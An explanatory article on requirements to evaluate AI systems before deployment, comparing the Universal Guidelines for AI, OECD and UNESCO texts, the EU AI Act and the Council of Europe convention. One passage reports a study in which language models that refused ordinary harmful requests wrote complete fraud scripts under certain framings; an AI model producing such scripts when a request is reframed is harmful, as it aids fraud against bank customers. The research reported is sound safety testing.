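# Requirements to evaluate AI systems before deployment, in AI principles and in law

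## The documents and the kinds of checks they call for

A pre-deployment evaluation requirement forbids anyone to put an artificial intelligence (AI) system to use until someone has evaluated it in a specified way. A system is deployed when it begins its real work, such as sorting job applications or flagging tax returns. These requirements appear in statements of principle, such as the Universal Guidelines for AI of 2018, and in legislation, of which the European Union's AI Act is the best-known example. They differ in legal force and in the kind of check they call for.

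Requiring evaluation before deployment is an idea much older than AI. Since 1938, companies have had to give the US government evidence that a new medicine is safe before selling it in the country. Congress passed that rule after an antibacterial syrup made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people, and in 1962 it also required evidence that the medicine works. Aviation authorities certify an airliner's design before any aircraft of that type carries passengers. Many countries require a study of the environmental effects of dams, motorways and other large building projects before officials decide whether to approve them. This practice goes back to a US statute of 1970 and gave AI policy the term "impact assessment". In all these fields the evaluator has something fairly definite to examine, such as a drug at a certain dose for a certain illness, a wing or a river valley. AI software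 is less definite because the same program can serve many purposes and its maker can change it quickly.

### Documents by legal force

Statements of principle are not legally binding. Civil society groups write them, and so do companies, as Google did in 2018. Governments also adopt them jointly. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, agreed a set of AI principles in 2019, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. A government that ignores such an agreement may still face criticism. Principles matter mainly because lawmakers borrow from them. For instance, the definition of an AI system in the EU's AI Act closely follows the OECD's.

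The Framework Convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, is the first binding international treaty on AI. It binds only the signatories that ratify it. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed in June 2026, but ratifications have come more slowly. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), while in mid-June the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed Canada, Israel and Japan as having signed but not ratified. Under the terms the Council of Europe published, the convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three of the organisation's members.

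Statutes apply directly to companies and public bodies, and usually carry penalties. The AI Act is a statute, and it applies across the EU without national parliaments having to pass their own versions. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine banned practices. The next level is high-risk systems, which face strict requirements because of the area they are used in. The Commission names software that sorts CVs for recruitment as an example. Those requirements do not yet apply to such software because an amending law postponed them. That law has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for employment systems as 2 December 2027, sixteen months after the original one.

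The United States has no comparable federal statute, but it does have orders that bind only government agencies. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies what they must do before using "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Canada has had a directive on automated decisions by its federal departments since 2019. Private employers can ignore both, but a firm that hopes to sell software to either government probably cannot, because the agencies buying it will need documentation to meet their own requirements.

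Technical standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members agree on common ways of doing things. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) gives the example of a check for bias, where one standard may define "bias", another how to measure it, and a third how much of it is acceptable before a system goes into use. Other standards apply to the organisation rather than the product. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets out how to run a management system for AI, so a company could meet it and still sell a poor hiring tool. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

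In the US, frameworks fill much of the role that statutes fill in Europe. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, point to the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency. Organisations that follow it document their test sets, metrics and tools, but NIST expressly declined to prescribe how much evaluation is enough. They find that the AI Act similarly leaves most of the method to providers, though it makes evaluation a legal duty.

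Voluntary codes of practice resemble standards but are usually written for a particular group of companies. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a law firm's guide, lists one that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025 for general-purpose AI. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the code to show how it meets its duties under the EU AI Act.

### Providers, deployers, systems and models

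Suppose a company trains a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by analysing vast amounts of it. A software firm pays for access to the model and builds a hiring tool on it. The tool reads CVs, scores each applicant and gives recruiters a ranked list. A supermarket chain then buys the tool to fill jobs in its shops.

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a role for each of them. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, but people who use AI in their private lives don't count as deployers. The software firm is the provider of the hiring tool, the supermarket chain is its deployer, and the company that trained the language model is the provider of that model. If the supermarket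 chain had built the tool itself for its own recruiters, it would be both provider and deployer.

A model is different from a system, although people often use the words interchangeably. The UK government gives the example of GPT-4, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that uses it. The model finds patterns in data and turns an input into an output. The system is the product built around the model, including the screens, instructions and connections to other software that let a recruiter with no technical training use it. The European Commission applies the same distinction to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and it counts as a system because it usually has an interface as well.

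Under the Act, a model is "general-purpose" if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and other firms can build it into many different products. The company that trained the language model may never learn that a supermarket chain is using it to choose shelf-stackers. The software firm probably knows little about the text the model was trained on, and only the supermarket chain knows what its managers do with the ranked list. None of the three companies can evaluate the whole system alone, which is one reason there are several kinds of check.

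### Four kinds of check

Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a study for the US civil liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, observes that people often use "auditing", "impact assessment" and "evaluation" interchangeably, and argues that the terms risk losing their meaning. The definitions below are narrower than much everyday usage.

An impact assessment is a documented study, made before use and then updated, of what a system is for and whom it may help or harm. It may cover equality, human rights, privacy or the environment. The UK government's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024) advises employers to begin one before they approach suppliers, when they can still ask whether AI suits the problem. In its invented example, an employer wants software to write job descriptions. The employer consults potential applicants, who fear that the wording may put off qualified people, so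 it has a trained member of staff review every description before publication. The *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), uses a separate term, "impact evaluation", for a study of a system's effects once it is running.

An audit is a check of a system or organisation against stated criteria. A bias audit examines a system's inputs and outputs for unfair differences between groups of people. A compliance audit checks whether an organisation has followed its own policies or the law. *AI assurance?* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reserves the word "audit" for external scrutiny, but many companies also speak of internal audits, and here the term covers both. The institute says audits usually take place after a system is in use, which suits audits that check whether a system behaves as its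 makers claim. An audit required by law before deployment is less usual, and the auditor may have to work with test data because the system has not yet made any real decisions.

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements before anyone may sell or use it. Official texts differ on who performs it. The UK government describes it in one passage as work for a person or organisation independent of the product. The AI Act's definition doesn't specify who performs it, and the Act allows some providers to assess their own systems. The requirements for a high-risk system include risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. A provider whose system meets them marks it "CE", the mark also used on toys and electrical goods in Europe.

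Model evaluation tests what a model can do and how it behaves, apart from any single application. El Filali and Bedar describe three ways of doing it. Testers can run automatic benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule; ask people to judge the answers; or have another model judge them, which is cheap but passes on the judge's biases. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to do such testing. El Filali and Bedar also distinguish evaluation from risk assessment. A risk assessor sets out in advance which harms are possible and which are acceptable, while an evaluator runs the software to find out whether and how often the failures occur.

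| Check | Who usually does it | When | What it looks at | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | The deployer or provider, sometimes with outside help | Before purchase or first use, with later updates | Whom a particular use may help or harm | A report with planned safeguards |
| Audit | Outside auditors or internal staff | Often after use has begun; earlier where a rule demands it | Results or procedures, against stated criteria | Findings and recommendations |
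| Conformity assessment | The provider or an independent body | Before sale or first use | Whether a product meets legal requirements | A declaration or certificate |
| Model evaluation | The model's provider, sometimes outside testers | During development and before release | Abilities and behaviour of the model | Test scores and an account of weaknesses |

The checks also differ in how open their questions are. Bogen arranges assessments on a scale from broad exploration to measuring one defined quantity. Interviews with people whom a system may affect are at the exploratory end. Human rights impact assessments, which work through a set list of possible harms, are a step narrower. Bias audits and conformity assessment under the AI Act share the next step, and a technical test of a model's toxicity is at the narrow end. A narrow question gives a result that a regulator can act on, but it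 misses harms that nobody thought to ask about. Independence is separate from this scale, because a company and an outsider can each ask broad or narrow questions about the company's product.

### One hiring tool, four answers

The hiring tool could do well on one of these checks and badly on another. The language model's provider may have tested it on mathematics, programming and requests for dangerous information, with excellent results, but never on a CV. The software firm then adds its own instructions and scoring scheme. El Filali and Bedar stress that the format of the instructions, the settings and the surrounding software are all part of what a test measures, so the model's scores do not automatically carry over to the tool. Results also depend on the people included in the test. In an invented example from the UK government, a supplier claims that its interview transcription software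 is 97% accurate for native English speakers. On recordings that include non-native speakers, accuracy is 95%, which is lower than the supplier's figure but still above the buyer's benchmark of 90%.

Next, the software firm carries out a conformity assessment. It can show that it has a system for managing risk, that it has documented its data and that a recruiter can overrule the ranking. Bogen notes that under the Act much of this assessment consists of checking processes. Good processes make a fair and accurate tool more likely, but they cannot establish how it will rank the people who apply to one chain's shops, who may be quite different from the applicants in the firm's test data.

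A bias audit comes closer to answering that question. In an example invented by the UK government, an outside auditor finds that a recruitment model favours candidates from a certain area, which may matter because home address can correlate with ethnicity or age. A tool could have this fault even if its conformity file were in perfect order. But passing a bias audit doesn't show that a tool can identify good candidates. A tool that picked names at random would also treat every group alike, on average, and would be useless to the supermarket.

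Some of the harm may arise outside the software. People without a reliable internet connection may never submit a CV, and busy shop managers may interview the top five names without reading further. An impact assessment can identify these problems because it covers the whole hiring process. But the people who write it can foresee a problem and plan for it without ever measuring whether the tool ranks people sensibly. El Filali and Bedar write that risk work without testing stays "largely declarative and symbolic".

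The checks are most useful when companies share the results with each other. The UK government describes a hypothetical employer that asks its supplier for a bias audit of a CV-scoring system and learns that the system may disadvantage applicants with disabilities. The employer still buys the system, but sends applicants who declare a disability to a human reviewer and tells all applicants about this option. Only the employer could make this change, because it runs the recruitment, and it would not have known the change was needed without the supplier's audit.

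## What the requirement says and how it differs from a call for accountability

One of the twelve Universal Guidelines for AI contains both a requirement to evaluate a system before deployment and a general accountability clause. An accountability clause makes someone answer for an AI system but leaves open what they must do before using it. The Public Voice, a coalition of civil society groups, announced the guidelines in Brussels in October 2018, at an international conference of data protection officials. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Washington research group that founded the coalition, soon pressed the US government to adopt them. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2018), submitted to the National Science Foundation and dated three days after the guidelines, EPIC reported that more than 250 organisations and experts had endorsed them.

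### Two sentences in one guideline

The fifth guideline in The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), "Assessment and Accountability Obligation", covers evaluation and responsibility in separate sentences. Under the first, institutions should deploy an AI system "only after an adequate evaluation" of its purpose and objectives, benefits and risks. The second reads, "Institutions must be responsible for decisions made by an AI system."

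The evaluation sentence sets a condition that an institution has to meet before launch. The responsibility sentence applies while the system is making decisions, and an institution can obey either sentence while breaking the other. Suppose a city council starts using software to flag suspicious claims for housing benefit without first evaluating it. The software wrongly flags several hundred families, and the council apologises, restores their payments and compensates them. The council has taken responsibility, but it broke the evaluation sentence on the day it switched the software on, and would have broken it even if the software had never made a mistake. A bank might do the reverse, evaluating a lending system carefully and then telling a rejected applicant that the computer decided and nobody at the bank can explain or change the result.

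An outsider can detect a missing evaluation earlier than a lack of accountability. A journalist or regulator can ask for the evaluation on launch day, and if there isn't one, the institution has already failed to meet the requirement. To show that an institution has avoided accountability, they have to wait until a decision has hurt someone and the institution has refused to answer for it.

The evaluation sentence was a late addition. In a draft that The Public Voice circulated for comment, dated 9 October 2018, the "Accountability Obligation" contains only the responsibility sentence. The draft also called for institutions to assess the public safety risks of systems that control physical devices, but it set no deadline and had no similar provision for software that ranks or scores people. Two weeks later, the final text required evaluation of AI systems in general, before deployment. Evidently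 the coalition, or the people who commented on its draft, did not think responsibility already covered evaluation.

Read literally, the new sentence would still allow an institution to launch a system that its own evaluation had found dangerous. The coalition addressed this in a commentary, *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Explanatory Memorandum and References* (2018). According to the memorandum, a central purpose of the obligation is to determine "whether an AI system should be established", and if the assessment reveals substantial risks, "then the project should not move forward". It also calls for assessment both before and during deployment.

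The memorandum's examples of substantial risks concern public safety and cybersecurity. Its rule for stopping a project leaves out benefits, although the guideline lists them. Applied strictly, the rule would block a surgical robot that carries a substantial risk but saves more patients than surgeons do without it. EPIC repeated the strict rule in its comments to the National Science Foundation, but the same comments also mention establishing that risks "have been minimized and will be managed", and systems that no longer have "an acceptable benefit-cost ratio". A system could meet those two tests and still carry considerable risk. The guidelines' drafters seem not to have settled which test they meant.

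The memorandum limits the guidelines to systems that affect people's rights, so they would presumably not cover a program that predicts when a conveyor belt needs oil.

### Five questions to ask of any text

Suppose a city has an accountability clause that makes restaurant owners answerable for food poisoning, and another rule that forbids a restaurant to open until a municipal inspector has checked its kitchen against a hygiene code. The second rule specifies who does the evaluation (the inspector), what they evaluate (the kitchen), when (before opening), against what standard (the code) and what happens if the restaurant fails (it stays shut).

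Readers can use the same five questions to sort texts about AI. If a text's answer on timing lets evaluation wait until the system is in use, the text contains no pre-deployment evaluation requirement, however detailed it is otherwise. The answers on the evaluator, the standard and the consequence show how easily an organisation could comply formally without changing its practices.

The table applies the questions to the Universal Guidelines and five other texts. It uses the 2024 revision of the intergovernmental principles in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI dates from 2021. The Asilomar AI Principles came out of a January 2017 conference in California held by the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit. For Google's AI Principles, the table uses the version published in February 2025, which replaced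 the company's 2018 list. The Framework Convention is the Council of Europe's treaty.

| Text | What is evaluated | When | By whom | Standard | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Guidelines, with memorandum | Purpose and objectives, benefits, risks | "only after" evaluation; again during use | Not specified | "adequate" | A project with "substantial risks" "should not move forward" |
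| OECD principles | Risks, including bias and risks to human rights, safety and privacy | "each phase of the AI system lifecycle on an ongoing basis" | "AI actors", according to their roles | No "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" | Means to override, repair or retire a harmful system |
| UNESCO Recommendation | "benefits, concerns and risks" | For systems that may threaten human rights, tests "before releasing them in the market" | "AI actors", under procedures that governments set | Human rights; a method "appropriate and proportional" to a legitimate aim | Measures to prevent the harm |
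| Asilomar Principles | Risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks" | Not specified | Not specified | Effort "commensurate with their expected impact" | "planning and mitigation" |
| Google's principles | Benefits and foreseeable risks | Throughout development and deployment | Google | Benefits "substantially outweigh" foreseeable risks | Google undertakes to deploy where it finds the standard met |
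| Framework Convention | Risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Repeatedly; tests before first use "where appropriate" | Each state decides | Severity and probability of the impact | States consider whether some uses need "a moratorium or ban" |

The OECD's text is mainly an accountability clause. AI actors, meaning the organisations and people who develop, deploy or operate AI, "should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems". The OECD's explanatory page, *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, distinguishes three words that people often treat as synonyms. Accountability is an expectation that guides conduct and lets an organisation explain why it acted as it did. Liability refers to adverse legal consequences. Responsibility can refer to a causal link between someone and an outcome, in legal or other contexts. The OECD chose "accountability" for its principle,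 so the principle does not by itself make anyone liable for harm. The page mentions audits, but only "where justified".

The 2024 revision brought the OECD principles somewhat closer to requiring evaluation. OECD members expanded the passage on managing risks and moved it into the accountability principle, so an accountable organisation now has to look for risks systematically, but does not have to do so before launch. The OECD does list testing and evaluation before deployment in its description of the AI system lifecycle, but adds that the phases are "not necessarily sequential". A company that released a chatbot, watched for problems and then fixed them could reasonably claim to be following the principles.

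UNESCO went further in two respects. First, its member states agreed that the choice to use AI must be justified. The method has to suit a legitimate aim, respect human rights and have "rigorous scientific foundations". The Universal Guidelines similarly require institutions to evaluate a system's purpose. Second, for systems that may threaten human rights, UNESCO calls for broad testing before release, in real-world conditions if necessary, as part of an ethical impact assessment. It has since published a tool for this assessment. That amounts to a pre-deployment evaluation requirement for one class of systems, though without legal force. The recommendation's weakness is that, beyond ruling out social scoring and mass surveillance, it includes measures to prevent harm but no general rule against releasing a system that tests badly.

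The Framework Convention would be binding. It requires states to ensure accountability for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and separately to maintain measures for assessing and reducing risks. Those measures must include testing before first use only "where appropriate", a phrase that governments could interpret very differently. The Council of Europe has written a method for these assessments, called HUDERIA, but states do not have to use it.

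The convention is also not in force. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database still listed the EU's ratification as the only one. Even after the convention takes effect, its effect on companies will depend on where they operate, because each party chooses how to deal with the private sector. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine has declared that it will take "other appropriate measures" to meet its obligation concerning them. The EU intends to meet its obligations through the AI Act, so the practical duties of a company selling there will come from that statute.

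The Asilomar Principles are the weakest of the six on when evaluation must happen. They call for AI systems to be safe, and "verifiably so where applicable and feasible", which implies that somebody checks, but no principle requires the check to happen before launch. Many of the signatories were thinking about much more powerful systems than those of 2017, and wrote in correspondingly general terms.

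Google's principles contain a clearer standard than most of the others. The company commits to developing and deploying AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, which it could hardly judge without some evaluation. But Google makes that judgement itself, and it can change the principles at any time. In the 2025 version, it dropped an earlier promise not to build AI for weapons.

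### What the Universal Guidelines leave open

The Universal Guidelines have the plainest requirement in the table, but an organisation could satisfy their wording with very little effort. For example, the supermarket chain that wants software to rank job applicants could have its recruitment manager try the tool on twenty old CVs. If the ranking looked sensible, the manager could write half a page that mentions the purpose, benefits and risks and recommends going ahead. Whether this is "adequate" depends on who is judging, because the coalition set no minimum for the number of tests, the kinds of harm or the quality of the evidence.

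EPIC's comments set a much more demanding standard, under which an adequate assessment has to review individual, societal, economic, political and technological impacts. At the individual level this might involve a privacy impact assessment, and at the societal level a study of public health or the economy. EPIC also wanted context-specific benchmarks for when a system is ready to deploy, and it wanted organisations to validate a system again when they move it to a new setting. It noted that a system trained on data from young adults in the United States would probably not give valid results for older people in Africa. The manager's twenty CVs would fall far short of this standard. However, the guidelines themselves contain none of these details, so a government that adopted only the guidelines would not be adopting EPIC's reading of them.

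The guidelines also leave open who should do the evaluation. The coalition assigns primary responsibility for AI systems to the institutions that fund, develop and deploy them, which suggests that those institutions will evaluate them. Their staff know the system and have access to it, but they may also have spent a year's budget on it and promised their superiors a launch date. The guidelines do not require an outside evaluator or give one a right to see the system. If the supermarket relied on the software firm's evaluation and the firm assumed that the supermarket would do its own, the wording would not settle which of them had failed to meet the requirement.

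The guidelines also don't require an institution to publish its evaluation. The two closest guidelines give people a right to know the basis of an AI decision that concerns them, and require that the public be able to learn which institution is responsible for a system. Under these, a rejected applicant could ask why the tool ranked her low and find out that the supermarket was responsible for it, without ever seeing the half-page evaluation on which the launch depended. EPIC thought that institutions should publish assessment results so that others could spot biases the evaluators had missed. It derived this from the transparency guideline, whose text does not mention assessments.

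The guidelines also set no penalties. No regulator enforces the memorandum's instruction to stop a risky project, and an institution that ignores it risks only criticism. The Public Voice asked for the guidelines to be adopted in ethical standards, national law and international agreements, where others could add penalties. *Bridging the intention-action gap in the Universal Guidelines on AI* (2023) praises the guidelines' intentions as comprehensive, but notes that the guidelines date from the early days of responsible AI, before the rush to adopt generative systems. Short principles of this kind probably have to be vague if several hundred organisations and experts are to endorse them within weeks. As a result, two institutions can both claim to comply after doing very different amounts of work.

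### Why the two ideas end up in one category

Researchers who count AI principles have tended to file evaluation under accountability, which makes it harder to tell how common the requirement is. The best-known count is *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jessica Fjeld, Nele Achten and colleagues at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center. It covers 36 sets of principles from governments, companies, civil society groups and others, including the Universal Guidelines, and one document could count under several headings. Accountability as such appeared in 25 documents (69%), impact assessments in 19 (53%), and evaluation and auditing in 17 (47%).

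All three headings belong to a wider theme that the Harvard team also called accountability. The team divided it into design (before deployment), monitoring (during use) and redress (after harm). It placed impact assessments under design, and evaluation and auditing under monitoring. Grouping these together makes sense, because an organisation can hardly explain the decisions of a system it has never studied. UNESCO's member states likewise called for impact assessments and audits to "ensure accountability". The Public Voice memorandum uses the word more broadly still, to cover explaining decisions, human review of a system's failures and shutting down a system that nobody can control.

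Because of this grouping, none of the figures is the share of documents that forbid deployment until someone has evaluated the system. The impact assessment heading covered general calls to identify and prevent harm in advance as well as calls for a formal study, and a document could count under it without making deployment depend on the result. The evaluation and auditing heading included checks on systems already in use. The two headings also overlap, so the 53% and 47% should not be added together. Judging by the table above, the share with a true pre-deployment requirement was probably well below 53%, although six texts are not much to base an estimate on.

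These counts cover principles from the late 2010s, before the AI Act and most other AI legislation. In *Worldwide AI Ethics*, a much larger review, Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues (2023) examined 200 guidelines and recommendations. They found accountability or liability in about two-thirds of them, close to the Harvard figure for accountability. But they combined auditability with transparency and had no separate category for evaluation before deployment, so their review does not provide a newer figure for impact assessments.

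### Would an accountable organisation evaluate anyway?

Someone might object that a separate evaluation requirement adds little to accountability except paperwork. On this view, an organisation that knows it will have to answer for harm already has every reason to look for problems before launch, since finding a fault early costs less than compensating its victims. It also understands its own system better than the author of any general rule, and can focus on the most dangerous parts.

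Amazon's experience with a recruitment tool lends this some support. Reuters reported in October 2018 that the company had built software to rate applicants, discovered that it marked down women, and abandoned it. The software had learned from the CVs of past applicants, most of whom were men. No AI law required Amazon to check for this. But the public learned of the fault from Reuters, more than a year after Amazon had abandoned the tool. Reuters also reported that recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations while searching for staff, whereas Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. A documented evaluation, finished before any recruiter had access, would have made that dispute easier to resolve.

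In most statements of principle, being "accountable" does not mean being certain to pay, though the objection also assumes that it does. Under the OECD's definitions, an organisation can be accountable, in that it owes an explanation, without being liable to pay anything. An organisation that expects only to explain itself has much less reason to spend money on tests.

Even legal liability may give a company too little reason to evaluate its system before launch. Suppose a launch has a 10% chance of causing €50 million of harm, and a €1 million evaluation would cut that chance to 2%. On average the evaluation prevents €4 million of harm (8% of €50 million), so society should want it done. A company that would have to pay for all the harm would want it too. But a start-up that would go bankrupt after paying €10 million would save only €800,000 on average (8% of €10 million), which is less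 than the evaluation costs. The same is true of a large company that expects to compensate only a fifth of the harm. With hiring software the share may be even smaller, because rejected applicants seldom find out that a program ranked them low, let alone why. Money is also a poor remedy for some harms, such as a wrongful arrest, which is another reason to act before they occur.

Liability also influences what an organisation looks for. A company's lawyers will ask about discrimination and injury because people sue over those. They have less reason to ask whether the purpose justifies using AI, or whether the benefits go to the people who bear the risks, because affected people can rarely sue over either. The Universal Guidelines give purpose and benefits the same importance as risks.

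Accountability is still necessary. A badly drafted evaluation requirement can produce the paperwork that the objector predicts, and an evaluation has little value if nobody has to act on it. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021), which examines impact assessments in fields such as the environment and privacy, finds the method promising for algorithms because it combines a description of possible harms with a way to identify who must remedy them. The study also warns against relying on self-assessment and narrow technical measures. If the council had evaluated its housing benefit software and learned that the software misread claims from people with two jobs, it would still have needed an official with the duty and the budget to fix the problem.

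## Evaluating the purpose of a system

The Universal Guidelines list purpose before benefits and risks, and an evaluator has to work in the same order. *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* (Uduimoh, Yusuf and Osho, 2026) describes software that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions used to flag risky housing benefit claims. About two-thirds of the claims it flagged over three years turned out to be legitimate, and officials spent about £4.4 million on unnecessary checks. Being right about one time in three may still be much better than picking at random if the software's purpose is to choose claims for an official to read a second time, but it is disastrous if the purpose is to stop payments.

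### How the AI Act fixes a purpose

The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". According to the European Commission, this includes the setting and conditions of use, and is determined by what the provider has written in instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation, not by the buyer's plans.

This description largely determines whether a system is high-risk. For example, a program that scores bank customers is high-risk if the provider sells it for judging creditworthiness, but not if the provider sells it for detecting financial fraud, because the Act makes an exception for that purpose, as Uduimoh and colleagues note.

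A provider therefore has a reason to describe its product carefully or evasively. The European Commission tries to limit evasion in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show a recruiter using the system to rank applicants. The guidelines are a draft and would not bind the courts even in final form. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, they also make clear that having a person make the final decision does not change a system's purpose and so does not remove its high-risk status.

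The purpose also determines what the provider has to test. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, a provider must test a high-risk system before sale, using measures and thresholds it has chosen in advance to suit the purpose. The Commission's *Article 10* page states that the data must also suit the purpose, including the people and places involved. Testers know whose CVs they need if a hiring tool's purpose is "ranking applicants for shop-floor jobs in Spanish supermarkets", but if it is "supporting HR teams", they could test almost anything and claim that the tool passed.

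For this reason, Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, recommends that regulators expect more precise and testable statements of purpose. A good statement would name the target population, the conditions of use, the excluded uses and anything the system depends on, such as a particular sensor or human check. Providers may resist because precision has commercial consequences. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that the scope of the first assessment determines who bears the cost of later ones. A provider that defines the purpose narrowly has less to assess, but its customers are more likely to need a new assessment when their needs change.

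### Legitimacy, fitness and necessity

Evaluating a system's purpose can mean asking any of three questions: whether the aim is lawful and acceptable (legitimacy), whether the system can achieve it (fitness), and whether achieving it requires AI at all (necessity). For example, a council that wants to detect false benefit claims has a legitimate aim, but software that mistakes people with two jobs for fraudsters is unfit for it. If most false claims are honest mistakes caused by a confusing form, the council may only need a better form rather than AI.

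| Text | Legitimacy | Fitness | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Guidelines, with memorandum | Yes, as part of evaluating "purpose and objectives" | Yes, in a separate guideline on accuracy and validity | Arguably, in deciding whether to establish a system |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 35 | Yes | Indirectly | Yes, for the use of personal data |
| EU AI Act | Mainly through its bans | Yes, for high-risk systems | Rarely |

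UNESCO's proportionality principle covers all three most clearly. Besides a legitimate aim and sound science, it requires that nothing done with an AI system go beyond what is needed to achieve the aim. An evaluator who followed it would have to consider the better form before buying software. UNESCO's tool for ethical impact assessments, published in 2023, turns the principle into screening questions, including some about alternatives that do not use AI. Neither the principle nor the tool is binding.

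The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is binding. Article 35 applies when an organisation plans to use personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Before starting, the organisation must describe its purposes and assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to them. If the council wanted to search claimants' bank transactions for undeclared wages, it would have to explain why tax records were not enough. The test concerns personal data, not AI, so the council could show that it needs the records without showing that a program should read them. In practice, the two questions are similar. The UK's data protection regulator, working under a very similar law, asks organisations in its template whether the processing achieves their purpose and whether they could achieve it another way.

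The AI Act deals mostly with whether a system is fit for its purpose. It bans a few purposes, and in some cases, such as live facial recognition by police in public places, it requires proof that the use is necessary. Otherwise a provider does not have to justify the purpose or explain why it requires AI. Article 9 limits the risks a provider must manage to those it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If the purpose itself is the problem, no design change will help, and the provider might never record the problem in its risk file. The Commission's draft guidelines state that a use is not lawful merely because they list it as high-risk, so the purpose must still comply with other laws.

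### The assumption that systems work

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, I. Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that policy discussions routinely take a system's fitness for granted. Debates about whether a system is fair, explainable or in line with human values tend to assume that it does what its seller claims. The paper sorts reported failures into four groups: impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, breakdowns in real use, and advertised abilities that the system never had. Raji and colleagues wanted policymakers to expect proof that a system works, and saw a role for consumer protection and product liability law.

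The paper does not establish that most AI fails, because a collection of failures can show how systems go wrong but not how often. AI has also improved enormously since 2022, and some engineering failures from that time would be easy to avoid now. But better models still cannot do impossible tasks, and a model that is excellent in general may be unfit for a particular job.

Uduimoh and colleagues provide recent evidence on that last point. They asked six commercial language models to label 150 messages of the kind that Nigerian bank customers receive as safe, suspicious or scam. Of these, 66 were safe messages written to resemble genuine alerts from banks such as GTBank and Kuda. Several models labelled most of the safe messages as suspicious or scam. Standard safety benchmarks could not have revealed this, because none of them contains Nigerian bank alerts and the only one that covers fraud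 has no classification task. In a second test, models that resisted ordinary harmful requests wrote complete fraud scripts when the researchers framed the request in certain ways. The set of messages is small and the researchers wrote it themselves, so the error rates may not hold for real traffic. Still, general test scores would not have warned a bank that its chatbot might tell customers to distrust the bank's own messages.

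EU lawmakers have partly addressed Raji and colleagues' criticism by requiring that high-risk systems be tested for fitness for purpose. The assumption they criticized seems more persistent in the United States. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) find that recent state and federal measures on independent evaluation concentrate on developers of the most powerful models and on catastrophic risks. The measures focus much less on whether ordinary products do what they are meant to do.

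### Reading emotions at work

A system's fitness for its purpose is hardest to judge when the system is accurate at a task that has no sound basis. Suppose a call centre wants software that watches its employees' faces and reports who is bored. The vendor has tested it on 10,000 photographs, and its labels matched those of human raters 95% of the time. That figure may be correct, but it measures agreement with raters who were also guessing from faces, and nobody asked the people in the photographs how they felt.

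In comments to the Dutch data protection authority in 2024, EPIC argued that such tools depend on heavily criticised studies, which claim that certain expressions correspond closely to certain emotions in every culture. In *Recital 44*, as published by the European Commission, EU lawmakers also cite "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems, since expressions of emotion vary across cultures, across situations and even within one person. An evaluator could catch the problem by applying Article 10, which requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their assumptions about what their data measure. The vendor would have to state its assumption that a rater's label is the same thing as a feeling, which would make the 95% figure much less impressive.

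The evaluation of the call centre's system should end before anyone examines the data, because the Act has banned the sale and use of AI to infer emotions in workplaces and schools since February 2025. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, the law firm's copy of the ban, lists one exception, for medical or safety reasons. Software that could accurately detect boredom would still be illegal, because lawmakers objected to the intrusion and the employer's power over staff as well as to inaccuracy. A year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action under this ban or the Act's others.

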